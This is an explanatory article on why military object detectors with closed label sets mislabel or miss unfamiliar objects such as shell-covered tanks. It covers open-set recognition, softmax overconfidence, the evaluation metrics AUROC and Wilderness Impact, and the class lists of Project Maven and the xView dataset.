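# Closed label sets in military object classifiers and the objects they cannot name

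## What a closed label set is and where it acts in a military recognition system

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the military term for software that detects objects such as vehicles, ships and aircraft in sensor data and assigns each one a category. Most current systems learn the categories from examples. People mark the objects in a large collection of images and give each a label from a fixed list, called the closed label set. A neural network then adjusts its internal weights until its outputs match the labels. After training, the network can output only labels from that list, so it either gives any other kind of object one of those labels or doesn't report it.

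Researchers call the premise behind this design the closed-world or closed-set assumption. Denzler, Rodner and colleagues, in *Beyond the closed-world assumption*, describe it as giving every test sample the most plausible class from a set fixed during training. Their counterexample is factory quality control, where even the expert supervising the training cannot list every defect that will occur. An army likewise cannot list every way an opponent might deliberately alter equipment, or every civilian object in the same area.

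A hypothetical detector has five classes: tank, armoured personnel carrier, truck, car and person. A tank drives into view under an improvised metal shell that hides its hull and most of its turret. Russian forces began fielding such vehicles in Ukraine in the spring of 2024, built on ordinary T-62, T-72 and T-80 tanks, and Ukrainian soldiers nicknamed them mobile barns. In this example, the detector's training data included no images of one.

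### From the sensor to the analyst's screen

The image may come from a drone's camera or from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture from echoes gathered along the sensor's path and works at night and through cloud. The class list plays no part at this step, so the shelled tank is present in the image's pixels regardless of how later steps process it.

Software next looks for regions that may contain a target. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, trace the standard military design to a 1993 proposal from Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. A fast pre-screening pass discards the parts of a large scene that obviously hold no target. A discrimination stage examines the remaining regions more carefully and separates real targets from false alarms caused by natural clutter. Only objects that pass this stage reach the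 classifier, which assigns a category or even a particular model, such as a Boeing 737 rather than an Airbus A330. Pre-screening depends little on the class list, since its older forms mostly compare a bright spot with its surroundings. Discrimination depends on the list more, because somebody has to decide what counts as a real target.

Zhou and colleagues use "detection" for the first two stages together and "classification" for the last. In general computer vision, a detector does both jobs, drawing a box round each object and giving the box a class and a score. A classifier only assigns a class to an image or region that something else has already picked out.

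The list acts most directly when the model scores a region. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* that the core operation of all common detectors is to take a region of the image and estimate the probability that each of the N known classes is present. Many also add a background class for regions that contain no labelled object. With that class, the five-class detector has six outputs per region, none of which means "some other vehicle".

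The software then keeps a box only if its score for one of the listed classes exceeds a threshold, say 0.5. Because that score measures how closely an object resembles something on the list, the list determines which objects get reported as well as what they are called.

Detections that pass the earlier steps go to people or to other software. In the US military's Maven Smart System, they appear inside a yellow box on the user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the labels. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a public page of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, describes the other common form of output, which consists of tip-offs and alerts sent to analysts, to the staff who direct the sensors,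 and to other systems. No new objects are added at this stage, so the reviewer starts from what the earlier steps let through.

### A wrong name or no report

The five-class detector can fail on the shelled tank in two ways. It can give the tank the wrong label from its list. If the flat metal sides produce a score of 0.74 for "truck", which is above the 0.5 threshold, a box marked "truck" appears on the screen. The detector can also report nothing, because the shed-like shape scores below 0.5 for every listed class.

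Tests on everyday photographs show that detectors can assign wrong labels with high confidence. Dhamija and colleagues ran a widely used detector, Faster R-CNN, that had been trained on 20 classes, none of them elephants. It labelled an elephant "cow" with a score of 0.96. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021) shows the same type of detector labelling sheep as cows and horses, with scores between 90% and 98%. These figures do not carry over to radar or overhead imagery, but the pattern is still worrying because the errors fall on lookalikes, which are common among military objects. ATR engineers use the word "confuser" for an object that resembles a target but is not on the target list.

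Better networks do not necessarily solve this problem. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) studied how classifiers handle objects that lie outside the label set but close to a class inside it, using collections of bird species, aircraft models and general photographs. The classifiers accepted many of these objects with high confidence, and a stronger encoder (the part of the network that turns an image into features) could make the problem worse.

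A missing report is harder to catch than a wrong label. An analyst who checks a box marked "truck" can see that the object inside is something else, but nobody has a reason to check an object that the software left unmarked. Few people will go back over the unmarked parts of an image when there is so much imagery to review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite imaging company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Wrong labels can also go unnoticed. CSIS notes that software can largely automate jobs like counting vehicles, and a count can include the mislabeled object without anyone checking the box.

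Research on detectors has paid much more attention to wrong labels than to unreported objects. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (Miller, Nicholson and colleagues, 2017) defines absolute open-set error as the number of times a detector gives an unknown object a known label. The ideal value is zero, and a detector that ignored every shelled tank would reach it. That may be good enough for a delivery robot, but not for a force that wants to know what is coming up the road.

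Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, separate the aim of finding known objects without interference from unknown ones from the aim of also finding the unknown objects and marking them as unknown. They argue that the second aim is ill-posed without limits on what counts as an object. It is unclear, for example, whether a detector should count a car's tyre or side mirror. Their remedy still requires people to choose a category in advance, but a broader one, and the detector must find every member of it. In the five-class example, the category could be "ground vehicle", and the detector should box every ground vehicle and output "unknown" where none of the vehicle classes fits. The shelled tank belongs to that category, but a haystack does not.

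### Unknown classes and familiar classes in new conditions

A known class is one on the training list. An unknown class is one that is not on the list but turns up in use. For detectors this division is too coarse, because training images are full of things that nobody labelled. The 2017 paper by Miller and colleagues therefore uses a scheme with three groups, which it takes from earlier work by Scheirer, Jain and Boult:

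- Known classes (often "known knowns") have labelled examples in the training data. Here they are the tanks, carriers, trucks, cars and people.
- Known unknowns are present in training as negative examples, things the detector learns to treat as background. Barns, hedges and farm machinery would belong here if they stood unlabelled in the training images.
- Unknown unknowns are absent from training altogether, so the detector has learned neither to report them nor to ignore them.

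In their 2021 paper, Miller and colleagues trace open-set errors to the last group. The shelled tank seems to be an unknown unknown, but its resemblance to a barn complicates this. If the training images contained many unlabelled barns, the detector has learned to ignore roughly barn-like shapes, and it may also ignore a vehicle that looks like a barn.

Another complication is that the object under the shell is a tank, and "tank" is on the list. An input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD), a term that covers two situations. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) illustrate them with a classifier trained to recognize dogs and cats. A dog in a raincoat against a dark background is a known class in new conditions, so "dog" is still the right label. They call this covariate shift. A fox is a new class that neither label fits,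 which they call semantic shift. The fox may well look more like the training dogs than the dog in the raincoat does, so how unusual an image looks is, by itself, a poor guide to which kind of shift has occurred.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) makes the distinction more exact by dividing the properties of an image into semantic attributes, which determine the category, and covariate attributes, which can vary while the category stays the same. The two are easy to tell apart for an ordinary tank in snow or a tracked rocket launcher outside the label set. The snow is a covariate attribute, and the launcher differs from a tank in its semantic attributes.

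The correct output for the shelled tank depends on what the label "tank" was meant to cover. If it covers any tank, whatever the crew has welded on, the shell is a covariate attribute and the correct output is "tank", not "unknown". ATR engineers would file the case under extended operating conditions, which in Zhou and colleagues include changes of configuration as well as camouflage and viewing angle. But a force might want to track these vehicles separately, since crews have used them to clear mines at the head of an assault. Then the shell is part of what defines the class, the class is missing from the list, and "unknown" is the best available answer. Because the pixels are identical in both cases, no method that uses only the image can determine which answer is right.

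Researchers use inconsistent terms for these cases. Dhamija and colleagues use "unknown knowns" for new views of known objects, for example in snow or rain. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses the same term for ordinary test images of known classes. The phrase "a known class in new conditions" is longer but harder to misread.

### Why ordinary accuracy tests miss the problem

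Developers usually test a classifier by splitting one collection of labelled images into a training set and a test set. Both sets contain the same classes, so every test object has a correct label in the classifier's label set, and the test never includes an object that no label fits.

Suppose the five-class model, with no way to decline, labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, an accuracy of 95%. In the field it receives 1,000 similar images and 250 more of objects outside the list. It gets all 250 wrong because none of its labels is correct for them, and its accuracy falls to 950 out of 1,250, or 76%. This drop cannot be predicted from the original test because it depends on how many unlisted objects turn up. Two models with the same 95% test accuracy could also score those 250 images very differently. One might give its wrong labels high scores, while the other gives them low scores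 that a threshold could catch.

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, the paper that first formalised the problem, put the difference into two words. Classification chooses between given classes. Recognition picks out some classes from a much larger space of things the system does not recognise. Open-set recognition is the second task: to label members of the known classes correctly and to reject members of unknown ones. They also proposed a measure of how far a test departs from the closed case:

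openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

Openness is calculated from the number of classes used in training, the number the system has to identify (the target classes), and the number that appear in testing or use. If the same five classes make up all three groups, openness is 0%, as it is in any ordinary classification test. If 15 kinds of object appear in use, ten of them unlisted, openness rises to 29%; with 95 kinds it is 68%. The formula does not account for how often each class appears or how closely it resembles a target, so it describes a test but does not predict an error rate.

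MSTAR, a US collection of airborne radar images from the 1990s with ten types of vehicle, is still a standard benchmark in radar research. Zhou and colleagues report that recent methods have come close to saturating it, but a near-perfect score on this closed test does not measure how a classifier handles other types of vehicle, which is what matters in the field.

Tests of detectors are slightly more informative, because their images do contain unlabelled objects and a false box lowers the score. Dhamija and colleagues still conclude that the standard protocols overestimate real-world performance. The protocols do not sufficiently test whether a detector rejects unknown objects, and they do not distinguish a false box on an unknown object from one on random background texture.

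A test restricted to listed classes cannot measure how often a detector gives unlisted objects a known label. The remedy is to include unlisted objects in the test and label them. For their 2021 paper, Miller and colleagues took a collection with 80 labelled classes, kept 50 as known, and removed every image containing any of the other 30 from the training data. They used those 30 classes as unknown unknowns in the test. The 2017 paper by Miller and colleagues used computer-generated indoor scenes with 182 kinds of object, 100 of them unknown to the detector. Across 30,000 images, at the setting that best balanced missed objects against false detections, a standard detector gave unknown objects a known label 18,331 times.

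### Measuring separation with AUROC

A system that can output "unknown" needs a score for how familiar an input is and a rejection threshold below which it withholds a class name. The usual measure of how well such a score separates known from unknown inputs is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen known input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen unknown one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

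Suppose four images of listed vehicles receive familiarity scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.55, and three images of unlisted objects receive 0.85, 0.50 and 0.30. That makes 12 pairs of one listed and one unlisted image. The unlisted object at 0.85 outranks the listed vehicles at 0.80 and 0.55. The other ten pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 83%.

The AUROC, 83% in the example, does not depend on any particular threshold, so it is more useful for comparing methods than for choosing a setting. With a threshold of 0.52, the system accepts all four listed vehicles and one of the three unlisted objects. Raising the threshold to 0.87 excludes all three unlisted objects but also half of the listed vehicles.

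AUROC also doesn't depend on whether the names are right. A model could label every tank "truck" and every truck "tank" without changing its AUROC, so researchers also report accuracy on the known classes. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026), a study of radar target recognition under jamming, reports a network that had an accuracy of 96.29% on known targets and accepted 99.75% of them as known. Its AUROC was 90.53%, which means that in nearly one in ten pairs of a known and an unknown target, the network scored the unknown target as at least as familiar as the known one.

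## How the list of classes is chosen

An object gets its own class when someone with a budget wants to find it, the sensor shows it clearly enough to recognise, and the developers have enough labelled images of it. If any of these conditions is not met, the object can be left off the list without anyone deciding to exclude it.

### Project Maven's first 38 classes

Project Maven began in April 2017 as a Pentagon effort to apply computer vision to drone video, which the military was collecting faster than its analysts could watch it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, experts from industry and universities had advised the Department of Defense to start with a narrow problem with plenty of data, where an occasional failure would not be disastrous. Sorting footage fitted that advice and targeting did not, but the founders wanted targeting from the outset, Manson writes in *Inside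 the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her 2026 book *Project Maven*. A class missing from the list slows a video analyst down, but it can do far more harm when people use the same detections to pick targets.

In July 2017 Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, said its immediate focus was 38 classes of objects that represented the kinds of things the Department of Defense needed to detect, especially in the fight against the Islamic State. The department's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* reports his remarks but does not name the classes. The first algorithm to reach the field, in December 2017, identified people, vehicles and different types of building in video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Such broad classes suit a war against an armed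 group that travels in ordinary cars and uses ordinary houses, but they are less useful against an army with several models of tank.

Even a high-priority object needs training images before it can become a class. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who launched Maven, was thinking about China's growing military power, but the first images came from places like Iraq, Somalia and Afghanistan because American drones were flying there, as Manson told The Wire China. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Maven team had to gather new images of Russian tanks and get its suppliers to retrain their algorithms. It began a big effort to collect images of Chinese vessels only in 2023, and has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer.

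Little else about the classes is public. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, notes that Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified. NGA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, took over the programme's imagery work in 2023. According to its public page, Maven has generated millions of labels, but the page lists no classes, and DefenseScoop (2026) describes the organisations in charge as largely tight-lipped. The Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon AI chief quoted by Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. Outsiders can learn part of the list from the objects that officials and reporters happen to mention, such as tanks, rocket launchers and destroyers, but they cannot tell from these mentions which objects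 the list leaves out.

### What the labels cost

*Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book, reports that training a single algorithm for Maven might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. One algorithm may cover one class or several, so this is not a figure per class. If labelling an image took two minutes and checking it took one (invented figures), 10,000 images would take 500 hours.

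For some objects, images are harder to get than people to label them, and a larger labelling budget doesn't help when only a few dozen pictures exist. When Maven's developers wanted to detect submarines, they found that the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission. The Navy handed over such data only after some resistance, according to the same review, and the developers added hundreds of thousands of inputs from sources such as port cameras, infrared systems and buoys.

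Maven first used volunteers from the armed services to label images, but their labels were inconsistent, and some of them got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. It then turned to commercial suppliers, with mixed results, and Manson told The Wire China that labelling problems persist. In July 2024 NGA gave Scale AI a one-year, $24 million contract to label data for Maven, according to NGA's *Contract Announcements*.

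The next contract, Sequoia, was much larger. In September 2024, NGA invited bids for its biggest labelling effort to date, which could last up to seven years and be worth up to $708 million, and posted the full request on a classified site (NGA, 2024). On 25 September 2025 it awarded the contract to Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia startup founded in 2020. The company's partners include the defence contractor BAE Systems and Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract*.

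In August 2026 Enabled Intelligence brought in Seekr to build AI agents that speed up labelling and checking. Edwards (2026) reports in *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA* that the agents are meant to preserve the company's 95% accuracy standard. If that means 95% of labels are right, a set of 10,000 still contains about 500 wrong ones. Automation probably helps most with objects that existing models already recognise, so it is less useful for a new class.

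NGA may order up to $708 million of work under the contract, including work on text and business software. Spread evenly over seven years, that maximum is about $101 million a year for many programmes across NGA and the Defense Department. Someone still has to choose which objects to label. Tom's Hardware reported that a March 2026 Pentagon memo ordered oversight of Maven to move from NGA to the department's Chief Digital and AI Officer, which may change who makes that choice for Maven.

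NGA also wants to convert more of its analysts' structured observations into labels. This should be cheaper than labeling images from scratch, but analysts mostly record what they are asked to look for, so the labels will tend to follow existing priorities.

### The 60 classes of xView

xView is a public collection of satellite images with about a million labelled objects, and its class list is open to inspection. Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018), in *xView*, describe how they made it. The team came from NGA, the satellite company DigitalGlobe and the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, a Pentagon office that works with technology firms. They started with a wide group of categories and cut it to 60, without giving a rule for the cut. The uses they had in mind included estimating population from buildings, estimating income from the number of vehicles, and finding damage after disasters.

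Resolution ruled out some classes. Each pixel in xView's images covers 0.3 metres of ground, and the smallest labelled objects are about three metres long, or ten pixels. A person seen from above is roughly half a metre across, less than two pixels, so xView has no class for people, though Maven's drone video algorithm had one.

Seven of the 60 classes are general and have finer classes beneath them. Another nine stand alone.

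| General class | Number of finer classes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering vehicle | 13 | excavator, tower crane, cement mixer |
| Maritime vessel | 9 | ferry, oil tanker, yacht |
| Truck | 8 | pickup truck, cargo truck |
| Railway vehicle | 5 | locomotive, flat car |
| Building | 5 | shed, aircraft hangar |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 2 | small aircraft, passenger or cargo plane |
| Passenger vehicle | 2 | small car, bus |
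| (none) | 9 | helicopter, helipad, storage tank |

None of the 60 classes is specifically military, even though two of the three organisations behind the list belong to the US defence establishment. Three of the names, as *RT-OVAD* writes them out, include the word "tank", but only in the sense of a container for liquid: "storage tank", "tank car" and "truck tractor with liquid tank". The labels for helicopters, hangars, helipads and cargo trucks do not distinguish military from civilian ones. The MSTAR radar collection, by contrast, contains only ground vehicles, including the T-72 tank.

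xView's general classes cover some military objects. A warship is a maritime vessel, and a fighter jet is a fixed-wing aircraft. But a tank has no suitable label even among the general classes, because xView has no class for ground vehicles as a whole and a tank is not a truck or a passenger, railway or engineering vehicle in the usual sense.

Lam and colleagues trained a detector on three versions of the images and measured its average precision for each class, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both how many objects the detector finds and how many of its boxes are right. The best version averaged 0.26. Rarity did not explain the differences between classes well. That version scored 0.67 for passenger and cargo planes and 0.58 for helicopters, yet small cars, the second most common class, did worse than several rarer ones. The pickup truck class and the hut and tent class each had over a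 thousand examples but scored below 0.01. The researchers point to size and background, since planes are large and mostly stand on plain runways.

A current detector would score higher, but the comparison still suggests that the number of examples is not the only obstacle. It provides little evidence about the rarest classes. Each of the public release's three parts may contain as few as five examples of a class, so a test score can depend on a handful of objects.

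The labels also contain errors. Experts labelled a sample from each batch and compared their labels with the workers'. A batch passed if the workers had found at least 95% of the experts' objects and at least 75% of the workers' boxes were correct. If the experts had labelled 1,000 objects, the workers could miss 50 of them and draw 316 wrong boxes, and the batch would still pass.

Later projects inherit these choices. *Seeing poverty from space, how much can it be tuned?* (2021) reused xView's labels to study poverty, merging them into ten broader classes that left out helicopters and five other classes. Merging labels is easy, but splitting "cargo truck" into military and civilian trucks would require somebody to look at every cargo truck again, and 0.3-metre pixels might not show the difference. A tank that nobody labelled in 2018 remains unlabelled in every project that reuses the data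 unless somebody marks it.

### Coarse and fine classes

The five-class detector from the earlier example could use a shorter list, with "vehicle" replacing tank, armoured personnel carrier, truck and car. This class would also cover rocket launchers, tractors and the tank under its metal shell, so nobody would need to decide whether that tank still counts as a tank. The detector could still miss it, because broadening a class does not add images of unusual vehicles to the training data. An analyst who wanted to know whether armour was approaching would also learn very little from a box marked "vehicle".

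The list could also be more specific, with "T-62", "T-72" and "T-80" in place of "tank". The analyst would then learn much more from a correct label, but a T-90, which "tank" covered, would have no correct label. Each class would also have fewer training images. Ten thousand pictures of tanks might include 6,000 of one model and 500 of another.

Fine-grained classes can also make a detector miss an object by splitting its score among similar classes. Suppose the scores for a region add up to one, and the detector gives 0.35 to T-72, 0.30 to T-62, 0.28 to T-80 and 0.07 to truck. None of these passes the threshold of 0.5, so the software reports nothing. The three tank scores add up to 0.93, so software that grouped those classes could use their total to report "tank" without naming the model.

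xView's labellers worked in a similar way. Each was responsible for one general category and chose a finer class only when confident, falling back to the general class otherwise. This is sensible for a person, but it causes trouble when a detector treats all 60 classes as separate alternatives. "Fixed-wing aircraft" then means an aircraft that the labeller could not place more exactly, although every passenger plane is also a fixed-wing aircraft. In the best version of the experiment the general class scored 0.12, against 0.67 for passenger and cargo planes. Some of that gap may simply reflect poor views of the leftover aircraft.

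### A class called "other"

Developers can add a sixth class, "other", for everything outside the five, and train it on images of, say, tractors, buses and excavators. The network learns features that separate these vehicles from the listed classes, perhaps large rear wheels, rows of windows and digging arms. It will probably label a tractor of an unfamiliar make "other". But the shelled tank has none of those features, and the network can still label it "truck" if its flat sides look more like a truck's than a bus's.

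More varied training images help with the objects they show and with similar ones, but they can't cover everything left out, because developers can only collect what they have thought of or come across. A team that built its "other" class in 2023 could not have included Russia's shell-covered tanks, which appeared the following spring. Adding variety can also cause errors. If "other" contains many box-shaped farm trailers, the detector may start putting real trucks there.

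Labellers also need a clear rule for when to use "other". If they use it whenever they can't make out an object, the network learns to call blurred tanks and half-hidden trucks "other". Labelling these objects with a more general class, as xView's labellers did, avoids this as long as a suitable one exists.

An "other" class works best when the developers can name in advance the objects that the detector is likely to mistake for targets. If a detector keeps marking farm tractors as tanks, training it on a few thousand images of tractors labelled "other" may well stop the error. But the developers could just as easily call the class "tractor", since they have already paid for the labelling.

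## How an unfamiliar object receives a familiar label

The last layer of a classifier gives each class on the list a raw score, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into shares that add up to one:

share of a class = e^(its logit) / (sum of e^(logit) over all the classes)

Raising e (about 2.718) to each logit makes every share positive, and a class whose logit is one point higher than another's gets a share about 2.7 times as large.

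Suppose the five-class model receives a cropped image of the shelled tank. Trucks were the only large vehicles with flat, box-like sides in its training images, so "truck" gets the highest logit.

| Class | Logit | e^(logit) | Share | Share if every logit doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 2 | 7.39 | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| Armoured personnel carrier | 1 | 2.72 | 0.017 | under 0.001 |
| Truck | 5 | 148.41 | 0.908 | 0.996 |
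| Car | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| Person | −1 | 0.37 | 0.002 | under 0.001 |

The model labels the tank "truck" with a score of about 0.91. Doubling every logit raises the score to 0.996, although the classes stay in the same order and the model has no new information about the object. Longer training can also raise the score by increasing the logits, because larger logits reduce the penalty on training images that the model already labels correctly.

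Softmax also discards information about how well the object fits the list as a whole. If all five logits drop by 10, so that even "truck" has a logit of −5, the shares don't change, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The shares must also add up to one, so the model cannot give all five classes a score near zero. Five equal shares of 0.2 are the closest it can come to "none of these", but a blurred vehicle that could be any of the five would produce the same output. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult blame this forced choice for how easy it is to generate images that no person would assign to a class but that a network assigns to one with high confidence.

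A background class adds a sixth share. If its logit for the shelled tank is 3, the share for "truck" falls only to 0.81. As with an "other" class, the training images cannot cover everything the background class would need to reject. Dhamija and colleagues also note that detectors of this type compare each class's share with the threshold separately, without checking whether background has the largest share. Developers design them this way because background often scores higher than the correct class, even on known objects.

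### The space beyond the training data

Softmax always gives some listed class a sizeable share of the total score, even when the object is unfamiliar. Whether that share is very high depends on where the classifier draws its boundaries.

A classifier that separates cars from trucks by length alone might be trained on cars up to 5 metres long and trucks 6 to 12 metres long. A boundary at 5.5 metres would label all the training data correctly, but it would also label a 40-metre barge a truck. If the truck's logit exceeds the car's by twice the number of metres past the boundary, a 6-metre truck scores 0.73 for "truck", an 8-metre truck scores 0.99, and the barge scores almost exactly 1. The barge scores highest because it is furthest from the cars, even though it is far from every truck in the training data.

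Scheirer and colleagues called this problem open-space risk in their 2013 paper on open-set recognition. Open space is the part of the space of possible inputs that lies far from any known training example. For a given class, the risk compares two volumes, both measured inside a large ball that contains the training data:

open-space risk = open space labelled as the class / all space labelled as the class

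In the one-dimensional example, suppose the measurement stops at 100 metres. The classifier labels 94.5 metres of the scale "truck", and 88 of those metres lie beyond the longest training truck, so the risk is 0.93. Extending the scale to 1,000 metres raises the risk to 0.99. A second boundary at 13 metres would cut it to 0.13, but nothing in ordinary training leads the classifier to add one, since no training example is longer than 13 metres.

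### Why confidence can grow with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a large family of neural networks behaves similarly in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. ReLU, a function that many networks apply between layers, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network that uses ReLU this way divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

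The proof multiplies all of an input's values by a growing number, which moves the input outward along a straight line. Because these regions are convex, a straight line cannot re-enter one it has left. There are finitely many regions, so the input must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. The lead of the logit with the highest rate grows without limit, and the softmax share of its class approaches one. The doubled logits in the table show one step of this process.

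The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the final region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak. A more serious restriction is that input values must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. The proof also does not cover the smoother functions that some newer detectors use in place of ReLU.

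To test whether the effect matters within the range of real images, the researchers trained networks on four collections of small pictures and scaled up random noise until each network was 99.9% confident about it. The median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. They then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. The networks were still more than 95% confident about 98.7% to 99.9% of the resulting images, depending on the collection.

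The researchers' results for ordinary pictures were less extreme than those for noise. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes of animals and vehicles, had an average top score of 0.95 on test images of those classes. The average was 0.80 on pictures of house numbers and 0.76 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with other classes. The researchers also trained a version of the network to score all ten classes equally on noise. Its average fell to 0.26 on house numbers, which look unlike the CIFAR-10 pictures, but stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, whose pictures are similar to CIFAR-10's.

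The shelled tank belongs with the similar pictures. It lies close to the trucks because it shares the features by which the network recognises them. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls confident errors on lookalikes the familiarity trap. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, attribute these errors to overlap between the features of known and unknown classes, which also defeats the common method of rejecting low-confidence inputs. A boundary enclosing the trucks on every side would exclude the barge but could still include the shelled tank.

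### How Dhamija and colleagues tested detectors

Dhamija and colleagues grouped detectors by how they handle regions that contain no listed object. Early designs such as OverFeat had only the listed classes and forced every region into one of them, which caused so many false detections that developers abandoned the approach. Faster R-CNN and SSD add a background class, while RetinaNet gives each class an independent yes-or-no score. The YOLO family first estimates objectness, which its developers present as the probability that a region contains one of the known objects. Dhamija and colleagues found that this estimate is also high for many unknown objects, so it works more like an estimate of whether the region contains any object at all.

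They compared Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and YOLOv2, using the 20 everyday classes of PASCAL VOC as the known classes. Their opening illustration shows the elephant that Faster R-CNN labelled "cow" at 0.96, along with a "horse" label from the same detector at 0.93. The two scores must come from separate boxes, since the class scores for one region cannot add up to more than one. The RetinaNet picture shows a "cow" label at 0.77.

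The test mixes ordinary test images with images that contain none of the 20 classes, so that every box on the added images is an error. Fontanel, Tarantino and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection*, describe one of the mixes, which combines the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set of about 5,000 images with 4,952 images from another collection, COCO. Dhamija and colleagues measured the damage with a new quantity, Wilderness Impact, based on precision, the share of a detector's boxes that are correct:

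Wilderness Impact = (precision on known objects alone / precision with unknown objects added) − 1

Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes on the ordinary images and 80 are correct. On the added images it draws 25 more, all of them wrong. Precision falls from 80% to 64%, and the Wilderness Impact is 0.80/0.64 − 1, or 25%. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) writes the formula as the number of new errors divided by the number of original boxes, which gives the same result, 25/100. To be compared fairly, detectors must also find the same proportion of known objects, because a detector can avoid errors by drawing very few boxes. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) fixes that proportion at 80%.

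Detectors with a background class coped better with unknown objects than RetinaNet or YOLOv2, according to the summary of the results by Han, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection*. Han and colleagues also ran Faster R-CNN on mixes of the same kind, with a growing number of unlisted images:

| Unlisted images per ordinary test image | Wilderness Impact | Unknown objects given a known label |
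|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.25% | 6,015 |
| 1 | 16.14% | 12,409 |
| 4 | 32.89% | 48,618 |

If precision on the ordinary images were 90%, these figures would mean it fell to about 82%, 77% and 68%. The detector is the same in every row, so a Wilderness Impact figure means little without the mix of images used to measure it. A drone over farmland and one over a busy port could encounter very different proportions of unlisted objects.

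The counts in the last column include boxes with very low scores. When Han and colleagues raised the minimum score to 0.1, the number of mislabelled objects in the equal mix fell from 12,409 to 9,477, but the Wilderness Impact fell only from 16.14% to 16.00%. The errors that lower precision therefore seem to be mostly those with higher scores, and a threshold high enough to remove them would also remove correct detections.

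### Newer detectors

Detectors have become much better at finding known objects since 2020, but they still put familiar labels on unfamiliar things. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (2024) tested YOLOv9-E, then among the best detectors for COCO's 80 everyday classes, on simple photographs that contained none of those classes. The detector still drew boxes and labeled them with those classes. The paper also reports that as detectors improve, false boxes on background remain common while other kinds of error become rarer.

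In the most informative recent comparison, *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) tested Faster R-CNN and two newer designs, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, on images from which they had removed every known class, including objects the original labellers had missed. For detectors trained on the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, they separated close lookalikes, such as foxes, leopards and zebras, from less similar objects. They also trained versions on street scenes and tested them on even less similar objects.

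The more closely an unknown object resembled the known classes, the more often it received a known label, so a vehicle that looks like a truck is more likely to be called one. Most unknown objects got no box, especially the least similar ones. RT-DETR was by far the most accurate of the three designs on the PASCAL VOC classes, but the main results average the designs together, so they don't show whether it also mislabels fewer unknown objects.

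Researchers were still building tests for this problem in 2026. *Beyond Known Objects* treats all 80 COCO classes as known, and its test set contains 4,943 known and 1,853 unknown objects in 890 images. COCO has four times as many classes as PASCAL VOC, but many ordinary objects still don't belong to any of them.

### Separate yes-or-no scores

Giving each class its own yes-or-no score, as RetinaNet does, looks like a simple solution. The usual formula is:

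score of a class = 1 / (1 + e^(−its logit))

These scores do not have to add up to one, so a detector of this type can give every class a low score when an object fits none of them. For example, if all five logits are −3, each class scores about 0.05 and the detector reports nothing, whereas softmax would give each class 0.2.

A classifier that uses a separate yes-or-no test for each class can still give an unknown object a high score, because the region assigned to each class has no outer limit. In the length example, the test for "truck" learns to reject short objects because the cars are short, but nothing in the training data teaches it to reject a 40-metre barge. The reasoning of Hein and colleagues suggests the same, although their theorem is about softmax. Far enough out along a straight line, each logit rises or falls at a constant rate. If all of them fall, the answer is "none",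 but if any of them rises, the score for that class approaches one.

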